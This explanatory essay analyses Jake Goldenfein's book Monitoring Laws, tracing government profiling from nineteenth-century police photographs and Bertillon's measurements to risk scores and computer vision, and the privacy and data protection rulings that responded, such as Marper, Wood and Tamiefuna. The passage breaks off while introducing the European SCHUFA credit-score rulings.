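# Jake Goldenfein's Monitoring Laws: Profiling and Identity in the World State

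## The book's central claim: law and profiling hold different ideas of a person

*Monitoring Laws: Profiling and Identity in the World State* (2019) is a short academic book by the law and technology scholar Jake Goldenfein. It covers government profiling, from nineteenth-century police photographs to software said to read personality from a face, and the laws that courts and legislatures have used to limit it. Goldenfein thinks those laws have had limited success because the people who made them had a different idea of what a person is from the people who build profiling systems.

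In 2019 Goldenfein was a postdoctoral research fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative in New York and a lecturer in law at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia. Melbourne Law School's profile page now lists him as an associate professor there and a chief investigator in a national research centre on automated decision-making. *Monitoring Laws* was his first monograph, and he still works on the subject. His University of Melbourne profile lists a 2026 chapter on who the "human" is in "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who oversees an automated decision. Cambridge University Press published *Monitoring Laws* in print on 24 October 2019 and online on 8 November. Some citations give 2020, as does the criminology catalogue KrimDok for the print edition.

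After an opening chapter that sets out the argument, most of the book's ten chapters come in pairs, with one on a technology for profiling people and the next on the legal response to it. *The Image and Institutional Identity* covers police photography and registers of habitual criminals, and *Images and Biometrics* covers the response in European privacy law. *Dossiers, Behavioural Data, and Secret Speculation* deals with the secret files of political police, and *Data Subject Rights and the Importance of Access* with the rights of access and correction. *Automation, Actuarial Identity, and Law Enforcement Informatics* discusses risk scores and predictive policing, followed by *Algorithmic Accountability and the Statistical Legal Subject*, on attempts to make automated decisions fair and explainable. The eighth chapter, *From Photographic Image to Computer Vision*, is about computer vision.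 Its partner, *Person, Place, and Contest in the World State*, differs from the earlier legal chapters because it deals with legal ideas that are still emerging and a proposal of Goldenfein's own. In the brief closing chapter, *Law and Legal Automation in the World State*, he suggests thinking of the digital environments that steer people's behaviour as new jurisdictions, in which law takes another form.

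### Profiling, identity and the legal subject

Profiling means collecting and analysing information about people, whether with a card index or a neural network, to classify them or predict what they will do. Goldenfein's article *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019), published the same year as the book, starts from a narrower legal definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main statute on personal data. That definition includes the automated evaluation of certain traits of a person. Goldenfein concludes from it that putting someone in a category has legal significance even if nobody goes on to treat her worse because of it.

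Identity is hard to define because the answer to "who is this person?" depends on where one looks. A police register supplies an institutional identity, such as a name, a photograph and a list of convictions. Statistics about similar people supply an actuarial identity, such as a risk score. People also have their own views of themselves. Much of the book's argument is about which of these identities the law protects.

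The legal subject is the law's conception of a person, with the capacities and rights that the law assigns. Lawyers also use the term "legal persons", which Kurki's *Legal Personhood* describes as beings that hold rights or duties, or at least could hold rights, under some legal system. A car manufacturer can be a legal person, and so is a child, though with fewer powers than an adult. The law in force determines who has this status, as explained by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, and every human being has had it by default since the Second World War.

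The book focuses mainly on two bodies of law. One is privacy law, which it discusses mostly through Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if the law permits it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. If the police keep someone's photograph, that person can therefore ask a court whether the police had a good enough reason.

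Data protection law governs how organisations, including private companies, handle information about identifiable people. They must process the data lawfully, for a stated purpose, and keep it accurate. The people concerned, called data subjects, also have rights against the organisation. Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, lists those in the GDPR, including rights to access, correction and deletion, and a right not to be subject to automated decisions. In practice, a privacy claim often challenges the existence of a police file, while a request for correction challenges only its contents.

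### What "world state" means

According to the publisher's summary of *Monitoring Laws*, the opening chapter uses the "world state" of the subtitle as a metaphor for the process that translates the world and the people in it into the computational world. The phrase does not refer to a world government, though it is easy to read it that way in a book about governments watching people.

Goldenfein appears to have borrowed the term "world state" from computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. In his 2019 article, he writes that computer vision systems measure rather than see, and that they measure visual data, *x*, to determine a "world state", *w*. He cites a 2012 textbook by the computer scientist Simon Prince, which explains the idea in the chapter *Learning and inference in vision*. A camera supplies measurements *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel,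 and the world state *w* is whatever one wants to infer from them. Prince calls the inference regression if *w* varies continuously, like the pose of a body in three dimensions, and classification if *w* takes separate values, like the presence or absence of an object.

One set of measurements can fit several world states. In Prince's example, a lump of coal under bright light may give the same reading as white paper in dim light. The best a program can do is return the probability of each candidate world state given the measurements, written Pr(*w* | *x*). By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how well each candidate explains the reading and on how likely each one was before the measurement. If coal and paper explain the reading equally well, the answer comes entirely from the prior assumption.

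Prince says a program might, for example, infer a person's identity from a picture of her face, so it is easy to see why a legal scholar would pick up the term "world state." A world state is an estimate that someone may mistake for the world, and Goldenfein ends his article by urging critics of data science to expose the difference. He uses the phrase in more than one sense, though. For Prince, the world state *w* is an unknown quantity. In the opening chapter of Goldenfein's book, it is a process. The blurb in the book announcement he sent to a mailing list of internet researchers equates it with a "cyber-physical world" where automated classifications change what happens to people.

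### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Where law has succeeded in constraining profiling, it has done so by protecting identity.
2. The law in question treats individuals as the authors of who they are.
3. Current profiling systems treat individuals as patterns in data.
4. Existing legal protections therefore lose their grip.
5. Law therefore needs new legal relationships and new legal identities.

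These are claims of quite different kinds, and a reader should expect different kinds of evidence for them.

Premise 1 is a claim about legal history. It needs cases in which a court or legislature stopped or narrowed a profiling practice because of concern for identity. European privacy law offers a good candidate. The summary of *Images and Biometrics* describes a slow recognition that police identity databases could stigmatise people whom no court had convicted. Limits on profiling that came from somewhere else, such as a discrimination statute, a warrant requirement or a budget cut, would be evidence against the premise. The premise also needs a narrow enough definition of "identity" to be tested. If the word covers stigma, which concerns how other people see someone, as well as her self-image and her police record, then almost any harm that someone does with information is a harm to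 identity, and the premise could hardly be false.

Premise 2 requires a close reading of legal texts and of the reasons judges and legislators gave for them. In his announcement, Goldenfein describes privacy and data protection as regimes that establish the individual "as definer of their own selfhood". In the chapter on data subject rights, he traces this to informational self-determination, the German constitutional idea that people should be able to decide how others obtain and use information about them. He reads data protection's limits on profiling as resting on the idea that a person's self-image should be the main source of her identity.

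These rights are fairly modest, so they give the premise limited support. Being able to correct a wrong date of birth does not let a person decide who she is, and an organisation can have a duty to keep accurate records without any duty to accept her own account of herself. The premise seems safer as a claim about the ideals behind the law than as a claim about what the law gives people in practice.

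The claim that profiling systems treat people as patterns (premise 3) is partly technical, and engineers' papers can settle that part. A statistical risk score does classify a person by their resemblance to others. But in the chapter on automation, Goldenfein also argues that statistical systems have become the primary means by which states interpret and know individuals. "Primary" is a claim about quantity, and supporting it would take evidence about how many agency decisions involve a score, how often officials depart from it, and how much ordinary record-keeping continues alongside. A border officer checking a passport, for example, still mostly wants to know whether the traveller is the person in the register.

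The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Suppose police software gives a woman a high risk score because people with similar records went on to offend. She asks for her data and receives it. Every entry is correct, so she has nothing to rectify, and the score stands because it wasn't based on a mistake about her. A clash between two ideas of the person could thus defeat a legal right even when everyone obeys the law. Goldenfein argues more generally in his article that transparency rights developed as a defence against misrepresentation, and that they are less useful against systems whose makers claim to reveal the truth about people rather than approximate it.

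Premise 4 therefore needs support from cases like hers, in which people used their rights fully, organisations complied, and the profiling continued anyway. Examples of failure alone aren't enough, because failure can have more ordinary explanations, several of which appear in Goldenfein's article. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but it has exceptions for explicit consent, enabling legislation and contractual necessity, and a human decision-maker anywhere in the process might take the decision outside Article 22. A legislature could close these drafting gaps without changing its idea of what a person is.

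Other work on privacy law also does not rely on a clash between legal and computational ideas of a person. Solove argues that lawmakers and others often expect far more of privacy rights than those rights can deliver, which could be true even if programmers and judges fully agreed on what a person is. Goldenfein's own later chapter, *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), links the difficulty of applying privacy concepts consistently with the technology's spread and a better understanding of its supply chains. Pasquale's *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025) presents rights of access and explanation as remedies meant to reduce the harm of opaque automated judgments about people. If these rights reduce that harm even partly, "lose their grip" has to mean that the grip weakens, not that it disappears.

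The argument also has a logical gap, because premises 1 to 3 establish a mismatch between two ideas of a person but don't show that the mismatch makes law fail. A legislature can forbid the police to use facial recognition without holding any theory of the person, and the ban will bind officers and engineers whatever theory they hold. Goldenfein needs the further premise that law can restrain profiling well only through an idea of the person that fits the system in question. The opening chapter's diagnosis, that law has struggled because of contradictory ways of thinking about people, depends on some such premise. The article contains the beginning of a reply. In it he grants that total prohibitions of particular uses have their place, but objects that they leave untouched the wider belief that computation is the best way to know people. It is a further question whether law should target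 that belief, and many lawyers would be content to stop the harmful uses.

Premise 5 is a recommendation, so history alone cannot establish it. Goldenfein also has to show that new legal identities would work better than simpler remedies, such as tighter drafting, better-funded regulators or bans on particular uses. A design that engineers could build and a court could enforce would considerably strengthen his case. The two chapters that look ahead take up 27 of the book's 184 pages of text, so a sceptical reader should expect this premise to have the least support.

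Goldenfein argues that states create new identities for people by profiling them, and he asks law to create an identity in response. This request is easy to miss because so much of the book concerns registers, files and scores. In the ninth chapter, *Person, Place, and Contest in the World State*, he sketches a "composite" legal person that would stand between an individual and the systems that interpret her. Legal personhood allows for this, since law already treats companies as persons. The proposal is more unusual in that the new legal person would serve a human being who is already a legal person.

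## Identity as a record: police photographs, secret files and the rights they prompted

Institutional identity, the kind found in a police register, is the oldest form of identity in *Monitoring Laws*. In *The Image and Institutional Identity*, Goldenfein dates its modern form to police photography and the Habitual Criminal Registers. The police wanted photographs because a prisoner who gave a false name could pass as a first offender wherever no official knew his face.

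In an 1854 letter to *The Times*, James Gardner of Bristol gaol described using a photograph to identify a prisoner. The man, a stranger awaiting trial, was well dressed but barely literate, and his hands showed no sign of hard work. Gardner suspected he was a practised thief and sent his photograph to several places. A London officer recognised him from it, picked him out from thirty or forty other prisoners and gave evidence at his trial, and the judge sentenced him to six years. Goldenfein quotes the letter in *Police Photography and Privacy* (2013), which he wrote as a doctoral student, as an example of how well the method could work.

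### Registers, cameras and Bertillon's cards

Parliament made the practice systematic with the Habitual Criminals Act 1869 and its replacement, the Prevention of Crimes Act 1871, which set up a photographic register of what Victorians called the "dangerous classes". Officials trusted the register partly because of what Goldenfein calls the "mechanical objectivity" of the camera, which records whatever is in front of it, whereas a written description depends on what the clerk notices. The photograph showed only a face, but it made the label "habitual criminal", which the police had supplied, more credible.

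Scientists of the time encouraged the confusion. Physiognomists and phrenologists claimed to read character from the face and skull, and the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso looked for bodily signs of the born criminal. Goldenfein's article concludes that police photography tied an image to a named individual in a filing system and also marked that individual as a criminal type. The history supports the first conclusion more firmly than the second, because Gardner wanted to know who his prisoner was and could find out without a theory of what thieves look like.

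The registers soon grew too big to use. By 1873 the British collection held more than 43,000 images, and only a handful had helped to identify a reoffender. Filing by name is useless when the prisoner lies about his name, and no officer could leaf through 43,000 faces. Alphonse Bertillon, an official in the Paris police, solved the problem by filing people according to their bodies. In outline, his system worked like this:

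1. A clerk measured the prisoner: the length and breadth of the head, the left middle finger, the left foot, the forearm, the height and a few other dimensions. Bertillon chose parts of the body that change little in adults.
2. The clerk wrote the figures on a card, added eye colour, scars and other marks, and attached photographs.
3. Bertillon had divided each main measurement into three ranges, small, medium and large, with boundaries that put roughly a third of people in each.
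4. The clerk filed the card by head length, then within that group by head breadth, then by middle finger, and so on down to a single small compartment.
5. When a new prisoner arrived, a clerk took the same measurements, followed the same route to one compartment and compared the few cards in it. The photographs and scars settled whether any of them was the same man.

Seven such divisions give 3⁷, or 2,187, compartments. If 43,000 cards were spread evenly across them, each would hold about twenty. Real collections were less evenly spread because tall people tend to have long feet, and a clerk might have to search two compartments when a measurement was close to a boundary, but the system still made the search manageable.

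Goldenfein calls Bertillon's system the first to reduce images and their subjects to data for identification. Police now searched by a row of numbers and reached the photograph at the end. Bertillon used the numbers to tell individuals apart, whereas Francis Galton tried to picture a criminal type through composite portraits.

### Stigma as a legal harm

Administrative regulations that accompanied the Penal Servitude Act 1891 set an early limit on these files. British prisons were not to photograph untried prisoners, and if they did so anyway, they had to destroy the photographs, measurements and fingerprints after an acquittal.

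Protection under human rights law came later. At a rugby match in the early 1970s, police arrested a woman who was protesting against apartheid, photographed her by force and told her they would keep the pictures in case she caused trouble again. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints under the European Convention, rejected hers in 1973 because the police had not entered her home, the incident was public, and nobody had published the pictures. She pointed out that she would have been better off if she had been charged and acquitted, because the rule on destroying photographs would then have applied.

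In 1996 the Commission rejected a Finnish complaint about fingerprints and photographs because they contained no subjective judgments for the complainant to refute. The police had been attracted to the camera by this same objectivity, which had now become a reason to deny protection to the people it photographed.

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), took a different view. Police in Sheffield had arrested S., aged 11, for attempted robbery in January 2001, and Michael Marper for harassing his partner that March. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. The police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both and refused to destroy them, as English law then allowed. The British government argued that the records had no real effect on them unless they matched a future crime scene.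 It also said that the national database held about 181,000 DNA profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law, and that 8,251 of these had later matched crime-scene material, in cases that included 109 murders.

The judges accepted that the larger database had helped to solve crimes. But the figures didn't show how many convictions had depended on keeping unconvicted people's samples, and many of the matches would have happened without indefinite storage. The court ruled unanimously that the policy breached Article 8. It objected to a "blanket and indiscriminate" power that applied to any recordable offence and any age, with no time limit and no independent review. It also held that storing the data was itself an interference, whatever the police later did with them.

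The judges found stigma "of particular concern" because S. and Marper were entitled to the presumption of innocence, yet the police treated their data just like those of convicted criminals. The government replied that it kept the data only to enlarge its database. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the rule that police had to destroy volunteers' samples on request, since those samples were just as useful. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* reports that the authorities later destroyed the DNA records of innocent people.

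*Marper* is good but not conclusive evidence for Goldenfein's view that law has limited profiling by protecting identity. Stigma concerns the identity a record gives a person, and the judges said that states have less latitude where an important part of someone's identity is at stake. But a court could raise the objections about age, time limits and independent review against any intrusive power, including one unrelated to identity.

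A few months later, English judges dealt with photographs taken in the street. Andrew Wood, the media coordinator of Campaign Against Arms Trade, had attended the 2005 annual meeting of Reed Elsevier, the parent of a company that organised arms fairs. He had no convictions and had done nothing objectionable, according to Panopticon's *Privacy and the Police* (2009). As he left, a photographer working for the police openly took his picture. The police wanted to be able to identify him if they later learned of offences at the meeting, or if trouble followed at the arms fair.

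In *Wood v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that merely taking a photograph in a public place does not engage Article 8. It found that this case did engage it because, as 5RB's *Wood v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis (CA)* explains, Wood did not know why the police wanted the photographs or what they might do with them. Two of the three judges held that the police could keep the photographs for a few days but no longer, because the police had no reasonable basis for fearing that Wood would offend at the fair once it was clear that he had done nothing wrong at the meeting. Lord Justice Laws dissented, partly because the police had not put the photographs on a searchable database. Wood's diary of the case, *Judical Review*, records that the police confirmed in June 2009 that they had destroyed the photographs.

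### The Caripis complaint

Goldenfein focused his 2013 article on an Australian case with the opposite outcome. In October 2010 Lisa Caripis attended a climate rally at the Hazelwood coal-fired power station in Victoria. Protesters at earlier rallies had scaled fences and chained themselves to machinery. This time the police arrested nobody, but they recorded 70 minutes of video, 124 minutes of aerial footage and seven still photographs. Caripis appeared in the material, though the police had not recorded her name or any other details. She complained to the state's Privacy Commissioner that the police had no right to keep the images. The Commissioner rejected the complaint, and the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal did the same in 2012.

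Caripis relied mainly on data protection law, which required Victorian agencies to destroy personal information that was "no longer needed for any purpose". She said that "needed" should mean indispensable. The tribunal member, Steele, disagreed and accepted that the police needed the footage for intelligence and for planning their response to future protests. Steele also classed the footage as a record of a planned police response, which the police had to keep for seven years under the state's public records law. If it had fitted none of the official classes, they would have had to keep it indefinitely.

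Steele also rejected the privacy argument. She compared the case to *Friedl v Austria*, in which police had photographed people at a protest without noting names or entering the pictures in a data system. She found that Caripis had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because the protesters had invited photography and the publicity for the rally said that pictures would appear on Flickr.

Goldenfein objects that a picture in a police file has greater implications for someone than the same picture on Flickr. He is surely right, since police can use the picture to plan operations. He adds that *Friedl* was a weak precedent, because Austria had settled the case by destroying the images and paying compensation. But he concedes that the most important English ruling Steele overlooked would probably not have changed the result, and the public records law would still have been an obstacle for Caripis.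 Her defeat is therefore weak evidence that the expectation test was the problem.

### Does the "reasonable expectation" test have to go?

The reasonable expectation of privacy test has two parts: whether the person expected privacy, and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The test works for a peephole or a telephone tap, but on a public street it usually favours the police, since anyone may look at a passer-by. In the third chapter of *Monitoring Laws*, Goldenfein argues that privacy becomes meaningful for government profiling only when courts abandon the test and focus on data processing, the identification of people in images, and "systematisation", the building of organised records. His article cites a reason given by the American law professor Marc Jonathan Blitz, that a government can assemble a far more comprehensive record than any private onlooker and do far more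 damage with it.

*Marper* fits the claim because the judges never applied the reasonable expectation of privacy test. The English Court of Appeal's 2013 decision on John Catt also fits. Catt was an elderly protester whose attendance at demonstrations the police had recorded in a database of "domestic extremism", and the court ruled in his favour even though it said he had no reasonable expectation of privacy. *Wood* does not fit, because Lord Justice Laws asked about reasonable expectations and the police still lost.

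A later case from New Zealand is harder. At 4.20 one morning in November 2019, police in Auckland stopped a car, found that the driver had no licence and impounded the car. Mahia Tamiefuna, a passenger, had to get out. While he waited on the footpath, a detective photographed him, then put a picture on the national police intelligence database with his name and other details. The detective testified that he was not investigating any particular offence. 1News (2025) reported that the clothes in the photographs matched those in CCTV footage of a robbery three days earlier. The High Court convicted Tamiefuna of aggravated robbery.

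Tamiefuna argued that the police had subjected him to an unreasonable search, which New Zealand's Bill of Rights forbids. Under the country's case law, police conduct counts as a search if it invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the police had acted unlawfully but let the conviction stand. In *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the trial judge should have excluded the photographs. It quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial.

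The majority kept the test but also considered how the police used the information. Earlier judges had looked at such things as the place, the manner of collection and the nature of the information. The detective had taken the photograph to go with a database entry, so it would have been artificial to judge taking the photograph separately from keeping it. Once a named picture is in a database, the police can combine it with everything else they hold. The judges cited *Marper* and *Wood*, along with a 2015 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court had extended the expectation test to cover the systematic retention of information about public conduct.

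*Tamiefuna* therefore refutes Goldenfein's claim as he worded it, because a court used the test and the police lost. It also supports his reasons for the claim, because the majority reached its decision by concentrating on identification and databases, as he had recommended. Tamiefuna's victory was narrow, however, and depended on a combination of facts, including that the police had put him on the street. Justices Glazebrook and Kós applied the same test and found no reasonable expectation of privacy on a public footpath, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Court decision summary Tamiefuna v R 2025 NZSC 40*. Kós still thought the database entry unlawful, because neither statute nor common law permitted it.

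The New Zealand Parliament has since passed the *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026), which received royal assent on 24 September 2026, according to Parliament's records. The version that came back from the Justice Committee lets officers record anything they can see or hear in a public place for purposes that include intelligence, though some of the country's privacy principles still apply to the collection. New Zealand Police, in *The Policing Amendment Bill Proposed changes 2026* (2026), said the bill created no new powers, while the committee wrote that it went further than people had understood the law to go before the ruling. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner opposed the change as unnecessary in its *Privacy Commissioners Submission on Policing Amendment Bill* (2026). It also asked for regulations on how police store, use and destroy what they collect, but the committee declined to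 recommend them, MLex reported.

This sequence complicates an argument about ideas of the person, because legal powers and protections could change without anyone having to rethink what a person is. The majority found the search unlawful largely because it lacked statutory authority, so legislators could respond by providing that authority. In 1891 officials had protected acquitted prisoners with a rule about destroying photographs.

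### Secret dossiers and the right to see them

Police registers mostly listed people the police had arrested, but political police also kept files on people who had never had any contact with the criminal justice system. In his fourth chapter, Goldenfein traces much of the thinking behind modern intelligence surveillance to these nineteenth-century files. Agents gathered both important and trivial facts from many sources to predict what a person would do, and governments justified the work by citing the threat of political violence.

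A trivial fact can seem useful in a secret file because of the facts around it. Suppose an agent notes that a man reads a radical newspaper. This means little alone, but if the man also rents a room near a known conspirator and has stopped going to work, the agent may infer a plot. That inference can be wrong even if every fact is right, and the facts can be wrong too. Because the file is secret, the man can't check it, though he is the person most likely to notice an error. Goldenfein argues that this produced widespread anxiety about inaccuracy, which was later reflected in law.

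A much later case confirms that the anxiety was reasonable. In the 1990s Aurel Rotaru learned during a lawsuit that the Romanian intelligence service had him on file as a former member of a far-right movement. The service had confused him with another man of the same name, and did not admit the mistake until 1997. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2000, because Romanian law placed no adequate limits on such files and gave him no effective way to challenge his own.

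By the 1960s governments were moving their records onto computers, and people feared that the new statistical systems could also become intelligence systems. Legislatures responded with data protection laws, which included rights for data subjects to access and correct their data. In his fifth chapter, Goldenfein describes these rights as a way for individuals to participate in profiling by helping to keep the profilers' data accurate and relevant.

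The American scholar Alan Westin gave the clearest reasoning for these rights. According to *The Right of Access to Personal Data* (Mahieu, 2021), Westin proposed in 1967 that people should be told when someone puts information about them in a file, and should be able to examine the file, challenge its accuracy, have the challenge recorded and, in some cases, have the information deleted. He based this on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must treat people fairly before it deprives them of something. He also expected record-keepers to take more care if they knew people could read their own files. In 1973 the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà gave a more political justification. He saw access as a counterweight to the power of whoever holds the data, especially if people exercised their right of access together.

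Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a broader principle on 15 December 1983. Citizens had challenged a national census that would also have let officials use the answers to correct local population registers. The court allowed the census but struck down that use. It derived the right to informational self-determination from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. It reasoned that people who can't tell what the authorities know about them may stop going to meetings or joining protests. It added that no data is trivial under automatic processing, because a computer can combine any fact with others.

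Goldenfein traces the priority that data protection gives a person's self-image to the concept of informational self-determination. Mahieu finds little support for deriving the right of access from this concept, and the dates favour his view, since major data protection laws included access from the start, years before the census judgment. Goldenfein could reply that a principle can shape how lawyers understand a right without having created it. The judgment itself is a bigger difficulty for Goldenfein, because it falls short of making self-image the measure of identity. The court denied that people have absolute control over "their" data, on the ground that even personal information is a picture of social reality and does not belong to the individual alone.

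The rights to see and correct a file make sense only if there is a file, the file can be wrong, and the person it describes knows better than the people who wrote it. Rotaru's case met all three conditions. Caripis's did not, because the footage of her was accurate and left nothing to correct. S. and Marper objected to the police having their fingerprints, not to the accuracy of the prints. The third condition is also much more likely to hold for records of the past than for predictions, since a woman knows better than any agent which meetings she went to last year but may not know better what she will do next year.

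## Identity as a statistic: risk scores, computer vision and algorithmic accountability

Actuarial identity is based on statistics about similar people. An insurer relies on it when charging a 19-year-old driver more than a 50-year-old. The insurer knows how often drivers of each age crash but little about how this particular 19-year-old drives. In his sixth chapter, Goldenfein traces automated profiling to nineteenth-century statistics. He finds later origins in supermarket management and in operations research, the mathematical planning of military and industrial operations, which he follows through the Vietnam War.

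Criminal justice risk scores use the same arithmetic as supermarkets' analysis of shopping baskets. If 1,000 baskets contain pasta and 200 of those also contain olives, an analyst can report that 20 per cent of pasta buyers buy olives, and the shop can move the olives without knowing why people buy both. Dividing the number of people who commit a new offence after leaving prison by the total number released produces a risk score in the same way. Governments now use such tools, typically from private companies, for intelligence work, criminal justice risk assessments and predictive policing, which directs officers to the places or people that software associates with future crime.

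Risk scores are older than computers. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, dates the first parole prediction tool to 1927. It used 21 factors, including the nationality or race of the prisoner's father.

### A correct file and a 20 per cent risk

A correct file gives no protection against a score. Suppose 1,000 people share a risk category because they have the same age band, number of convictions and employment status. Within two years 200 of them reoffend, so the tool gives everyone in the category a risk of 20 per cent. Martin, one of the 1,000, asks for his file and finds every fact in it correct.

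If the file had listed another man's conviction, Martin could have had it removed and might have moved to a lower category. But he has nothing to correct, because the 20 per cent figure is accurate for the group. If he never offends again, he will be one of the 800 people in the group who were expected not to.

Martin may still feel that the figure isn't about him, and might point out that his sister has offered him a room. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 have a home to go to, and 25 of those reoffend. Their rate is 10 per cent, while the rate for the other 750 is about 23 per cent. Martin belongs to both the full group, with a 20 per cent rate, and the smaller one, with a 10 per cent rate. He can argue about which group an official should compare him with, but a right to correct errors won't settle that argument, because both figures are accurate.

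Courts are reluctant to decide guilt in this way. Geddes imagines a concert where 99 per cent of the audience didn't buy tickets. If a court relied on that percentage to convict a woman who had bought a ticket, it would punish her for what other people did. The comparison is limited, since a risk score is not a conviction and a parole board has to predict the future somehow. Geddes does not recommend banning algorithms from courts. She notes that the law's focus on a defendant's own state of mind is fairly modern. Pre-modern trials relied on evidence of character from the local community. The clash Goldenfein describes is therefore between profiling and one recent idea of the legal subject.

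### From Galton's portraits to neural networks

Goldenfein's eighth chapter turns from Martin's score, which is based on recorded events, to software that starts from a picture. His 2019 article on computer vision describes a precursor. In 1877 Francis Galton began combining portraits of criminals into single images, expecting the average to show what a criminal looks like. Averaging strengthens what faces share and blurs what they don't, so the supposed signs of criminality disappeared and left a picture of common humanity.

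Galton could only look for patterns that the eye can see. Neural networks removed this limit, and their breakthrough came in a contest to label pictures of objects. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published the ImageNet database in 2009. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied most of its labels. The winner of the first ImageNet competition, in 2010, labelled 71.8 per cent of the images correctly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student in Toronto, won with a neural network by a margin of 10.8 percentage points. *From Photographic Image to Computer Vision* treats this result as the start of a major shift in the field.

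A program that labels someone's personality from a photograph starts with the camera's measurements, usually a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so a small picture of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 120,000 numbers. The program condenses these into a representation, a shorter set of numbers that keeps what is useful for the task. Engineers used to choose the useful features by hand, such as distances between points on the face. In a deep neural network, the training process selects them, in increasingly abstract layers. VGG-Face, a network that Goldenfein discusses, turns a face into 4,096 scores. A classifier trained on labelled examples then converts such scores into a label.

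The meaning of that label depends on where the examples came from. In apparent personality analysis, the examples are labeled with what other people, often Mechanical Turk workers, thought of the person in the picture. A program that predicts these labels well has learned to predict first impressions. Other researchers have the much bolder aim of detecting a person's true personality.

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a classifier on 1,856 identity photographs, about half of which showed people with criminal convictions. They acknowledged that the two groups could not be told apart by eye or by simple measurements, but said that a neural network could separate them. Galton had seen the absence of a visible criminal type as a failure, while Wu and Zhang saw it as a reason to use a computer.

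### Computational empiricism

Goldenfein calls the outlook behind such work computational empiricism. Its adherents treat computed measurements as a privileged way of knowing what people are. They trust outside measurement over people's own accounts of themselves, let an automated process select which measurements matter, and believe the results expose a hidden layer of reality. He grants that none of this is unique to computer vision. Doctors with stethoscopes also learned to rely on the body over the patient's story. But machine learning automates much of the interpretation, which doctors had to do themselves when they listened to the sounds.

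Goldenfein attacks this claim to knowledge because fixing bias or error would leave it intact. When critics expose bias in a system, its makers improve it, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it reduced its facial recognition errors across skin tones and genders. The improvement then strengthens the case for using the system to classify everyone. He warns that unlimited measurement could produce "a fair, transparent, and non-prejudicial totalitarianism".

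A simpler way to attack a criminality detector, which requires no theory of computational empiricism, is to show that it doesn't work. If the photographs of convicts and non-convicts came from different places, the network might have learned to recognise the kind of photograph. A detector that does well in the laboratory can also do badly outside it. Suppose it correctly classifies 90 per cent of offenders and 90 per cent of everyone else. In a crowd of 1,000 that includes 10 offenders, it will pick out 9 of them along with 99 innocent people.

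Goldenfein replies that accuracy is unlikely to decide whether people accept such systems, because the funding and the political will to use them already exist. He cites the criminologist Nicole Rafter's history of phrenology. The phrenologists were wrong about skulls, but they helped persuade others to explain crime by measuring people, and this practice continued after their theory was abandoned.

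A recent Dutch case supports both sides. Probation officers used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry told the probation service to adjust the tool or stop using it. Ordinary checking did catch the errors, but only after officers had used the tool widely, and the ministry was willing to let them keep a corrected version.

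Goldenfein's answer is stronger for accurate classifiers. If software could reliably tell a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, its accuracy would make it more dangerous, and scientific criticism would not help.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

Algorithmic accountability is a package of measures meant to make automated decisions transparent, fair, explainable and open to challenge. Some come from administrative law, such as the duty to follow due process, and others are technical, such as a constraint that engineers build into a model so that it treats two groups alike. Goldenfein thinks law needs technical measures that actively limit how systems process data. But in *Algorithmic Accountability and the Statistical Legal Subject*, he sees a risk that data scientists and their corporate stakeholders will decide which calculations are "fair" and what information is an "explanation".

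The meaning of "fair" is more than a technical detail, as an invented example shows. A tool sorts two groups of 1,000 people into high and low risk. In both groups, half of those it labels high risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those it labels low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 800 |
| People who do not reoffend | 700 | 820 |
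| Of these, labelled high risk | 250 (36%) | 100 (12%) |

The company selling the tool can call it fair because people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups. But someone in group A who wouldn't reoffend is three times as likely to get the worse label as someone in group B who wouldn't, and she can call that unfair. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards. If the law requires only a "fair" system, the company may end up choosing which one to meet.

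Goldenfein similarly warns in his article that explanations may entrench automated decisions by narrowing the kinds of objections people can raise. An applicant who learns that she needed a slightly higher income can argue about her income, but may get no chance to argue that income was the wrong thing to measure.

### The European rulings on credit scores

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) now test these fears. In the first, a German woman, known as OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked to see her data and to have some allegedly incorrect entries erased. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in general terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

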